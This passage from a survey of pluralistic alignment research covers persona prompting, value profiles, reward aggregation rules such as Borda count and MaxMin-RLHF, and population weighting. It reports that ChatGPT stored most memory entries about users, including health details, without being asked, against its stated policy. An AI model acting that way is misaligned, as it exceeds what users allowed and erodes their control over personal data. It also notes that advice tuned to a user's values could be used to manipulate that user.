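| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, yet instruction-tuned models gave higher ratings when told to answer as a woman. Black raters did give higher ratings than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Even with that exaggeration, a model that started at the average rating would end up closer to Black raters' ratings, at 0.028 too high instead of 0.052 too low. The models' accuracy fell because higher ratings generally took them further from the human ones. Across models and groups, the correlation between the rise in a model's offensiveness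 ratings and the change in its similarity score was −0.93.

The same upward shift helped on politeness because the models' ratings had started too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. But only 5 of the 11 group descriptions moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. Most of the gain came from correcting ratings that were too low overall, so it is poor evidence that the models had learned anything about the groups.

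Eleven of the models came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version. Naming a group helped the base versions with every group, so instruction tuning is a likely source of the harm. Sorensen (2025) similarly found in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that current instruction tuning makes models worse at adopting different people's judgments and at matching the spread of human answers. But base models follow instructions poorly, so these findings are not a reason to use them. In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than base models before the prompt named anyone, a much larger advantage than the base models gained from the prompts. Larger instruction-tuned models matched people's ratings better overall, but size had almost no correlation with how much a model gained from a group description.

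Each text had only about six ratings, so many texts had a single Black or Asian rater, whose one rating stood for the whole group. A model that spreads its probability over several ratings scores badly against a single rating, even if that spread matches the group's views. To check for this, the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text. The base models' racial gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed, so much of the 0.089 gap between White and Black raters reflected how many people had rated each text. The gaps also shrank among instruction-tuned models, but every model still came closest to White raters. The effect of naming a group is less vulnerable to this problem, because the comparison uses the same raters with and without the prompt. When the researchers resampled the raters and models, the loss for Black raters stayed between 0.020 and 0.048.

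A group label can leave out differences between the group's members. In one example, four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment about men making laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, told to answer as a woman, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all".

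### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that such failures follow from how models learn. Online text rarely records its author's identity, and a text that mentions a blind person may well have been written by a sighted one. A model told to speak as a blind person therefore draws partly on what outsiders write about blind people. For example, when GPT-4 was told to answer a question about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it explained that it could not fully see images of the crowds at the border.

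Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal and connect it to a history of outsiders speaking for disabled people. Caretakers and relatives have often argued for medical treatment of autism, and their views have received more attention than autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma. A council that simulated blind residents instead of asking them could repeat this mistake.

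Their second argument is that models flatten groups, showing less variety within a group than really exists. They attribute this to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This step is less convincing, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real split. It is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model learns from the older residents' answers, 70% of which are "no". If it gives "no" a probability of 70%, its average loss is 0.61. If it gives "no" 99%, the loss rises to 1.39, because every "yes" adds a large penalty. Later training is a more plausible cause, since preference training can turn a 60% majority among annotators into 98% of a model's answers.

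Their experiment found flattening almost everywhere. They recruited 3,200 Americans and compared their written answers with those of four models from 2023, across 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, models answering as a White person were closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures of similarity for each of four models). The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the pattern held in just over half to two-thirds of comparisons for women, Generation Z, non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but mostly not for White people. The pattern did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or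 to rewrite a text more positively.

The models' answers also varied less than people's on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five possible positions. Raising the temperature did not fix this, and GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. These models are obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest. Comparing insiders with imitators is still a useful test for newer models, because it can detect an answer that sounds plausible only to outsiders.

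Wang and colleagues' third objection is that identity prompts present identity as what makes people differ. When told to answer as a Black woman, GPT-4 opened with phrases like "Hey girl!" Developers who use such prompts only to get a wider range of ideas don't need them. Random personal details, such as a pet's name and a favourite meal, gave a wider range of answers than demographic labels on three of the four models. On the fourth, astrology signs and personality types did well.

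### Changing the wording of the prompt

If a label such as "Hispanic woman" leads a model to draw on outsiders' descriptions of the group, a less direct cue might work better. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, using five open models and nine kinds of prompt. A prompt could assign the role directly ("You are..."), describe someone in the third person, or give the facts as interview answers. It could indicate identity with a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez", a plain description, or labelled categories such as race and gender.

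Interviews and names reduced stereotyping when the models wrote self-descriptions. The researchers counted words that appeared much more often for one group than for White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for several non-White ones. Interviews and names produced fewer of these words in all five models, and more varied descriptions in most. Models also sometimes answered English prompts in another language, in up to 10.5% of texts for Hispanic personas and at most 0.8% for other groups. Interviews and names nearly eliminated this in some models.

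However, names carry their own associations. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe people living in France. Wang and colleagues also found that using names often brought the models' answers closer to those of real Black participants, but helped less with White participants.

On 100 survey questions, the gains from better wording were small. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, a direct description gave an average distance of 0.14 from the real group's answers, and an interview reduced this to 0.12. Random answers scored 0.25. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random. The Llama model usually identified a group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it put more than 99.9% of its probability on one answer. This can be worse than guessing. In the town example, a model that answers "no" for every older resident has the majority right but is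 30 percentage points away from their real level of support, while a coin toss is 20 points away.

The two studies had different results for interview-style prompts. When Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their test with one, the instruction-tuned models did worse for all sixteen groups. The results also differ on which groups the models represent worst, since OLMo 2 7B matched Black Americans' survey answers best and White Americans' worst. The tasks differ, and a format that makes self-descriptions less stereotyped may not make ratings of offensiveness more accurate. Developers who use demographic prompts therefore need real answers from the group on the same task. Even with the best wording, a model cannot work out from a demographic prompt which older residents support the closure.

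### Learning from past choices

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, asked whether training could succeed where prompting fails. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual people's ratings, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans. The five tasks were the three that Occhipinti and colleagues later used, plus rating the sentiment of tweets and the safety of chatbot conversations. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. An ID number contains no information about a person, but the model can learn to associate it with that person's ratings during training.

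Demographics improved the predictions for new texts rated by familiar raters. Rater ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID gave no further gain. Neither helped noticeably with raters the model had never seen. An unfamiliar ID number could not have helped, but demographics should have if the model had learned how age or race relates to people's ratings.

The researchers found that the model had used demographics to recognise individuals. If the data contain only one Asian man in his fifties with a graduate degree, those four facts identify him. Demographics helped most with raters who had a unique combination of attributes, and made no consistent difference for raters who shared theirs with many others. A developer who tests a system on the same people it learned from could easily mistake this recognition of individuals for knowledge about groups.

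The result covers one main model, four attributes and ratings of texts. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics helped and ID numbers did not. Age seems to matter more for the street closure than for the politeness of an email, so a model could learn something real from a user's age. But the experiment is a good reason to prefer a person's own record when one exists.

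Past choices are scarce for new users, may be out of date if the user has changed, and predict best when the new decision resembles the old ones. The retired woman's ratings of restaurant recommendations would be little help in predicting her views on traffic. Even a relevant choice, such as her daily walk to the shops, can have several explanations.

### Summarising choices as values

A value profile is a short written description of what a person cares about. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used one language model, the encoder, to read some of a person's past ratings and describe the values that might explain them. A second model, the decoder, predicted the person's other ratings from this description alone. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the rest.

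To compare value profiles with other descriptions, they measured usable information:

I = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

Here Y is the person's rating, X is the item and R is the information the model has about the person. H is the model's average loss, with −log q as the loss as before, so I is how much having R reduces the average loss.

By this measure, age is a weak predictor of residents' views on the street closure. A model given only the town's 54% support has an average loss of 0.690. Adding the resident's age group reduces the loss by 0.079, or about 11%, to 0.611. The same predictions are correct for about 70% of residents, a figure that makes age seem much more informative.

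On the four large datasets in the study, examples of a person's own ratings provided the most information, and profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of it. This percentage compares reductions in loss and is not the accuracy of the predictions. If the examples reduced the loss by 0.30, a profile that kept 70% of the information would reduce it by 0.21.

Demographics generally added little. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, where they predicted answers better than value profiles did because they included political affiliation. Profiles and demographics together usually worked best. An invented example shows why a group can be a reasonable starting point that soon matters less. Among older residents, 30% support the closure. Suppose that 60% of those supporters have no car, compared with 20% of the opponents. Once the assistant learns that the woman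 has no car, the probability that she supports the closure rises from 30% to 56%:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56

One fact about her has already reversed the guess from her age.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into clusters by picking a few profiles that together predicted everyone's ratings well and assigning each person to the one that fitted best. In all three large datasets that recorded demographics, these clusters predicted ratings better than the best single demographic grouping, with the same number of groups or fewer. For the toxicity of chatbot conversations, two clusters beat grouping by country and kept 60% of the usable information. People in one cluster had a high tolerance for offensive language, while those in the other were more sensitive to it. When people were split into four clusters instead, each cluster was spread almost evenly across demographic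 groups. For the opinion surveys, the clusters largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the encoder had received no demographic information.

A profile is still a guess, because the encoder has to choose between possible explanations for a user's ratings. Someone who rates many comments as harmless might value free speech, or might just be used to rough language. A profile may also expose values that the user would rather keep private. Its advantage over a list of ratings or an ID number is that the user can read and correct it. The woman could replace "resists change to the neighbourhood" with "wants cleaner air". Sorensen and colleagues also argue that a description of people's values may be a fairer basis for representing them than demographics, because people do not choose their age or country of birth but can reflect on their values and decide whether to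 endorse them.

### Asking people about their values

A developer can also ask people directly what they value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a 57-item questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that measures how important a person considers each of 19 values, such as tradition and achievement. From 959 Americans, they selected 152 with very different priorities. They had Llama 3.1 8B give advice on dilemmas in which values conflict.

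Few of the 19 values matter to any one question, so their method selects the two that score highest when each value's importance to the user, relative to that user's average, is multiplied by its relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose the woman's relative importance scores are 1.0 for tradition, 0.8 for personal security and 0.6 for protecting nature. If the relevance of these values to the street closure is 0, 1 and 0.5, the products are 0, 0.8 and 0.3. The assistant would therefore emphasise personal security and protecting nature, and ignore tradition, even though it is her strongest value.

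The table shows how well the advice reflected users' priorities. The first score is a rank correlation between how important the relevant values were to the user and how strongly the advice expressed them. A score of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The second score is another model's rating of the reasoning, from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Match with the user's values | Quality of reasoning |
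|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The relevant values only | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The relevant values, plus add-ons trained to express them | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics made almost no difference, and selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying all of them. The researchers also tested the first four conditions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the order was the same. The comparison somewhat favours values, because the same questionnaire supplied both the prompt and the standard for judging the advice. But a demographic description that revealed much about people's values should have raised the score by more than 0.002.

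A language model also judged which values the advice expressed, and the effect was smaller when people judged it. Among 51 participants, selecting the relevant values raised ratings of how strongly the advice expressed them from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The study did not test whether users preferred the advice or would have made the choice it recommended. Both are worth testing, because people's stated preferences in PRISM were only weakly linked to what mattered to them in conversation.

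The method worked least well for users who gave high priority to power, status or achievement, perhaps because the model's training favours caution and concern for others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice matching a user's values is probably more persuasive, so a company could use the same profile to manipulate that user.

### Traits that nobody asked about

Chatbots often build a description of a user without asking any questions. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ACM Web Conference, examined the memories that ChatGPT had stored about users. Eighty participants requested their records under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and donated them to the researchers. The records contained 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the participants.

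Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed some that users phrased differently. A larger analysis, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found that 95% of 7,051 memory updates happened automatically. OpenAI tells users on its help pages that they are in control of what ChatGPT remembers, and also that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request. Users can review and delete entries, but this control depends on their checking what ChatGPT has already stored.

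Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the memory entries and judged that 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. About 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, and 35% of participants had health information in their memories. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. Psychological traits or states, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, appeared in 52% of entries. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample. The participants were regular users, mostly men, and only two were 65 or older.

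The researchers found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. This eases the concern about invented memories, but an accurate entry, such as the retired woman's complaint about a bus diversion, can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Her asthma would predict her view of the street closure much better, but it is sensitive health information. A rule against storing such data without permission would therefore make her assistant less accurate unless it asked her.

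A model can also infer who a user is without storing anything. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Fernandez and Bisazza (2025) gave models invented conversations containing stereotypical cues about a user's identity, then examined the models' internal activity and their answers to questions about the user. The models inferred demographic attributes from the cues, and for several groups the inference persisted even when the user explicitly claimed a different identity. If the woman mentions her grandchildren and her knitting, a model might treat her as a typical older resident without learning her age. Such inference has the same weakness as demographic prompting, and she has no written label to correct.

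Neplenbroek and colleagues reduced the problem with a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies an attribute from a model's internal activity. They used it to push that activity towards the identity the user had stated. This requires access to the model's internals, but a developer can detect the problem without it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable test, using pairs of conversations that are identical except that one contains cues such as foods or hobbies and the other contains neutral remarks. In the woman's case, a developer could replace knitting with gardening and check whether the assistant's recommendation changes.

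### Documenting personas and auditing groups

Researchers often test personalised systems on personas, which are invented users with a set of attributes. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that did this, published between 2023 and April 2025. Only 22 (35%) discussed whether their personas were representative. Twenty-seven (43%) targeted an unspecified general population, and 38 (60%) used artificial situations unlikely to resemble how people use language models. Personas included gender in 25 studies and age in 19, but disability in only five. A simulated consultation that left out disability would probably miss the residents who want exemptions for disabled drivers.

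The review proposes a checklist with six parts, which a council could apply to its own simulated residents:

- **Application:** what task the personas are for. Drafting a form needs less accuracy than forecasting its result.
- **Population:** whom they stand for, which attributes they have, and in what format the model receives them.
- **Data source:** whether the personas come from real records, an existing dataset or a language model, and how the researchers built them.
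- **Ecological validity:** whether the personas match the real population, and whether the test resembles real use. Few residents would begin a conversation by listing their age, race and income.
- **Reproducibility:** whether others can obtain the code and the complete set of personas, with enough documentation to repeat the test.
- **Generalisability:** how results compare with simpler methods and differ between social groups, and what limits the researchers' funding, background and choices might impose.

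Several of these items require demographics. A developer needs to know the ages of people in both the sample and the town to tell whether the sample resembles the town, and needs to know who belongs to a group to find out whether the system serves that group worse. Sorensen and colleagues recommend collecting demographics for this purpose, even though value profiles usually predict individuals better.

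Suppose the town replaces guesses based on age with assistants that use value profiles, and the assistants report the right view for 510 of the 600 younger residents and 240 of the 400 older ones. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but accuracy for older residents falls from 70% to 60%. The council would miss this decline unless it compared the results by age. It can collect residents' ages for that comparison without giving them to the assistants.

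## Turning conflicting preferences into the behaviour of one system

Suppose the council knows exactly what all 1,000 residents think about the street closure and wants to offer them a shared chatbot. When a resident asks whether the street should close, no single recommendation suits both the 540 supporters and the 460 opponents. The developer can train one model that settles the disagreement the same way for everyone, or adapt the model to groups or individuals so that it overrides fewer people's preferences.

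### From one shared model to one model per person

Let π be a model, and let r_u(x, y) be the score group u would give a reply y to prompt x. The group's average score for the model's replies is J_u(π) = E[r_u(x, y)], where y comes from π. The main options differ in how they use these averages.

| System | What training maximises | What it must know about the user |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one pooled reward | J(π), with a single r fitted to everyone's choices | Nothing |
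| One model, weighted rewards | Σ w_u J_u(π), with a weight w_u for each group | Nothing |
| One model, worst-off group first | min_u J_u(π) | Nothing |
| One model per group | J_g(π_g), separately for each group g | Their group |
| One model per person | J_i(π_i), separately for each person i | Their own choices or values |

In every case, training also applies the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. "One model per group" need not mean separate copies, because a single model can take the group label as input along with the prompt.

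If every resident judges 20 pairs of replies, a pooled reward learns from 20,000 comparisons, the rewards for the two age groups learn from 12,000 and 8,000, and each personal reward learns from 20. The personal rewards could suit the most people, but each has the least data to learn from.

### What a single reward does with disagreement

When there are only two replies, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. With three or more, the majority's favourite can lose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of replies is compared equally often, and the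 model can give any reply any score.

The result follows from how training sets the scores. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer reply a to reply b. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would improve the fit, and at that point every reply a satisfies

Σ_b 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = Σ_b p(a, b)

where the sums run over the other replies. The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted total, so the replies with higher actual totals must end up with higher scores. (The full proof adds a small term that keeps the scores finite, which does not change the order.)

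Suppose 55 people rank three replies A, B, C, from best to worst, and 45 rank them B, C, A. Each row below shows how many people prefer that reply to each of the others.

| Reply | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| B | 45 | – | 100 | 145 |
| C | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |

B wins by 145 to 110, although A beats B by 55 to 45. A also beats C, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head. Solving the equations gives scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, so the reward model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Strong tuning widens the gap. If the original model gave the three replies equally often, and tuning multiplied each reply's probability by e^(5r), where r is the reply's score, before rescaling, the tuned model would give B 93% of the time.

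A mediator might well recommend B, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last. But B wins only because C is on the list, even though C is nobody's favourite. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45. Whether a developer shows annotators a particular reply can therefore determine which of the others wins. The rule also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 36 of A's 55 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 109 and A would win.

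Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college application chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 point of benefit from 80% of users and gives 50 points to the other 20%. The average gain is 9.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. However, if a system did count how much people care, a few people with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else.

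*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats a caution from Dai and Fleisig about treating training as an election. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an unlimited number of replies and changes as developers collect more data. The Borda result holds exactly for a fixed set of replies but is only a guide to how a commercial system behaves.

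### Majority, worst-group and group-conditioned rules

Suppose the chatbot recommends either closing the street or keeping it open, and a reply suits a resident if it matches their view. If the chatbot recommends closure with probability q, its replies suit, on average, a share 0.3 + 0.4q of younger residents and 0.7 − 0.4q of older ones. Over the whole town, the share is 0.46 + 0.08q.

| Rule | Suits residents under 60 | Suits older residents | Suits all residents |
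|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: always recommend closure | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Worst group: recommend each option half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group-conditioned: recommend closure only to residents under 60 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Personal: match each resident's own view | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The majority rule satisfies as many people as a single reply can, but it gives most older residents a recommendation they disagree with. This would probably happen again on the next local issue if the generations divided the same way.

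The worst-group rule maximises the share of people suited in the worst-off group. Here it produces an even lottery, which suits 80 more older residents than the majority rule does but 120 fewer younger ones, a net loss of 40 across the town. Two neighbours with the same opinion could also get opposite advice by chance. The rule is much more attractive when a compromise exists. If closing the street with exemptions for disabled drivers suited 60% of each age group, the rule would select that reply without a lottery.

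*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds the worst-group rule into preference training. It first sorts annotators into a chosen number of clusters, each with its own reward model. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the clusters settle. It then tunes the language model in rounds, each time finding the cluster whose reward is lowest and adjusting the language model to raise that reward.

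In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were the same size, but this fell to 42%, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times larger. A 7-billion-parameter model tuned with the reward model from the unequal groups beat its untuned version in 45% of comparisons judged by the smaller group's taste. The worst-group method raised this to 60%, and raised the larger group's figure from 55% to 57.5%.

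The improvement for both groups suggests that their tastes were compatible. In another of the paper's experiments, the majority wanted film reviews to be positive and the minority wanted them short, and a review can be both. But a recommendation cannot both support and oppose the street closure, so the method would have to go against some users' preferences. The simulated annotators also fell into two clean clusters, which real people rarely do.

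The worst-group rule depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose that 140 of the 200 residents without a car support the closure, as do 400 of the 800 car owners. Always recommending closure then suits 70% of one group and 50% of the other, and no lottery can raise the lower figure. If the groups are based on car ownership, the worst-group rule would therefore accept the same reply as the majority rule. Rewards are also hard to compare between groups because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every score for one group changes none of its predicted choices but could stop that group from looking worst off.

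*MPO* (2025) shows that the worst-group rule amounts to using a weighted sum of rewards and letting the weights move towards whichever reward is lowest. Weighting the town's two age groups 0.6 and 0.4 produces the majority rule. With equal weights, every lottery has the same weighted total, including the even lottery, which treats the two groups alike. A developer who picks the weights therefore also chooses how much protection a minority gets, whether or not anyone has discussed who should make that choice.

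The group-conditioned rule suits 700 residents, far more than either rule that gives everyone the same reply. But it requires everyone's age and gives the wrong advice to the other 300, including the retired woman with asthma. The majority rule would suit her and the lottery would suit her half the time, so she does worst under the rule that suits the most residents.

Training for groups also requires data from each of them. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.5 million advertisements from Meta's public library instead of collecting ratings. The library reports the age, gender and region of the people who saw each advertisement. Regions with similar viewing patterns also had similar survey opinions (a correlation of 0.87), as did groups defined by age and gender (0.65). Models trained on the advertisements predicted survey answers better than their base versions.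 But advertisers choose whom to target, so viewing patterns partly reflect what they believe about a group.

### Learning more than one reward

*Distributional preference learning*, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts choices with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

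where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Training picks the means and standard deviations that make the recorded choices most likely. A large σ indicates that something missing from the data, such as who was judging, affects how people rate the reply.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The responses themselves accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two, although the model never saw which instruction an annotator had followed.

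A developer can use the spread to avoid replies that some people would strongly reject. If two replies both have a mean of 1, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other 0.5, their scores at the first percentile are about −3.7 and −0.2, so a cautious system would choose the second. In the same experiments, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts written to trick a chatbot. A version of the new method that ranked answers by their first percentile made this mistake for 13%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. These results are from 2023, and the models tested are now obsolete.

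In the street example, the method could show that a recommendation to close the street is divisive, but not which residents object. It also treats the scores of two replies as independent, even though a resident who likes one recommendation will usually dislike the other.

**Pairwise calibration** replaces the single reward with a small set of weighted reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls the set calibrated if, for any two replies, the total weight of the functions that score one of them higher (p̂) equals the share of people who prefer it (p). The error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over pairs of replies. In the street closure example, 54% of people prefer the supportive reply, so a single function that scores it higher has an error of (1 − 0.54)², or about 0.21. The error is zero if that function has a weight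 of 0.54 and a second function, which scores the other reply higher, has a weight of 0.46.

To build such a set, the researchers record the share of votes for each reply instead of only the winner. They train one reward model on these shares, then train the next on the first one's errors. After adding each model, they adjust all the weights to reduce the remaining error. The method needs several judgments per comparison but no information about who made them.

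On four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of human judgments, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single function that always picks a winner. The gains tapered off at about six models. This comparison somewhat favours the sets, because a single ordinary reward model can also express a 54–46 split through a small gap in scores, though tuning tends to turn that gap into a much larger majority.

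Halpern and colleagues suggest tuning a separate language model on each reward function. A chatbot could then show the user all the models' replies (Overton pluralism), use the one that fits a preference the user has stated (steerable pluralism), or pick one at random according to the reward functions' weights (distributional pluralism). The researchers also proved that a developer can remove the most extreme reward functions from a well-calibrated set without losing much accuracy, which helps if one of them would reward something that nearly everyone rejects.

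Pairwise comparisons cannot always show how many people favour each reply. If people split evenly on every pair of replies A, B and C, half of them might rank the replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B would be nobody's favourite. Or all six possible rankings might be equally common, so B would be the favourite of a third. Both populations produce the same pairwise results. A developer who needs to know people's favourites has to ask for full rankings or offer more than two replies at a time.

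Training **personal reward models** requires data that records who made each choice. A simple version is r_i(x, y) = θ_i · φ(x, y), where φ lists a reply's features and θ_i lists the weight person i gives each one. The developer learns φ from everyone's choices and then estimates θ_i from person i's choices. Suppose the two features are cleaner air and access by car, and φ is (1, −1) for the supportive reply and (−1, 1) for the opposing one. If the retired woman's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the replies score 0.6 and −0.6, and the model predicts a 77% chance that she prefers the supportive one.

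Sharing φ lets the system learn something from 20 comparisons, but it assumes that residents differ only in how they weigh the same features. If φ has no feature for exemptions, no choice of weights can represent the preferences of the 60 residents who want exemptions. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a model tuned to one person can become an echo chamber, so they keep their sets of rewards small.

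### Combining the answers of several models

A developer can also combine the outputs of models that represent different groups, without changing the rewards. In Modular Pluralism, a method from 2024, developers train small language models on text from different communities. Each small model responds to the question, and a larger model then summarises the responses, selects the one that fits the user, or turns each into a distribution of answers and averages the distributions. A developer can add a missing community without retraining the large model. However, Wu and colleagues point out in their work on Demographic Pluralism that each community supplies only one distribution.

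Their own method starts from public statistics instead of community texts. A language model selects characteristics relevant to the question, such as education or religion, to add to age and gender. The method lists every combination and estimates how common each one is by multiplying the shares of its individual characteristics. Another prompt removes implausible combinations. For each remaining group, a model writes several different perspectives and predicts a distribution of answers from each. The method averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

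On GlobalOpinionQA, which covers 28,763 combinations of country and question, Wu and colleagues measured error as a distance between distributions, where 0 means they are identical. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the distance was 0.408 when the prompt named only the country, 0.337 with Modular Pluralism and 0.276 with their method. In a separate test on four base models, their method also had lower error than training directly on survey results for three of the models. For the fourth, Mistral 7B, training on survey results was much better (0.217 against 0.292), so using a population's real answers can still work better than simulating the population in detail.

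### Why the weights need a justified partition

To combine groups into a population, the method has to count every person exactly once. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P(y | x) = Σ_g w_g P(y | x, g)

where w_g is the share of the population in group g. The formula holds only if the groups do not overlap and together include everyone. For the town's two age groups, it gives 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%.

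Now suppose a developer adds a third model for the 200 residents without cars, 70% of whom support the closure, and weights all three models by the size of their groups. The estimate becomes (420 + 120 + 140) / 1,200, or about 57%, because the developer has counted everyone without a car twice. Modular Pluralism has the same problem because people can belong to several online communities or none, so an equal average of its community models does not estimate the opinion of any particular population.

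Multiplying separate shares produces groups that don't overlap, but it can get their sizes wrong. If 40% of a town's 1,000 residents rent and 40% are older, multiplying gives an estimate of 160 older renters. If there are only 100, their opinions get 60% too much weight.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, equal weights had a small advantage over population weights (0.008 with Qwen3). Their "inverse" weights, meant to favour small groups, did almost exactly as well as equal weights, because they are proportional to 1 − w_g, which is nearly the same for every group when there are many groups. A developer might use equal weights because they reduce error on past surveys, but should not describe the result as giving each resident an equal say, since a small group counts as much as a large one.

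Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, stop treating the weights as shares of people. They prompt a model to play a large pool of characters with different attributes, and add characters where the pool's answers vary too little. They then choose weights w_j that make the pool reproduce the results of real survey questions, by minimising

Σ (r_ik − Σ_j w_j d_j,ik)² + α Σ_j |w_j|

Here r_ik is the share of real respondents who chose option k on question i, and d_j,ik is 1 if character j chose that option and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero, so only a small set of characters remains.

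Across 14 US surveys, the average squared error on questions left out of the fitting was 0.014, or roughly 12 percentage points for a typical answer option, at a cost of about $0.80 per survey. The method can be useful for a new question on a familiar subject, but different sets of weights can fit the same survey equally well. If two characters give identical answers to every fitted question, weight can move from one to the other without changing the fit, even if they disagree about the street. So the council could not treat a character's weight as the number of residents who think that way, or use the pool to find out what older renters want.

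### Whose feedback trains the model, and in what form

Most of these methods assume that the training data record disagreement in a usable form. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how much that form matters and what effect training on one group's feedback has. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The prompts all concerned gender. The responses came from a 7-billion-parameter model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

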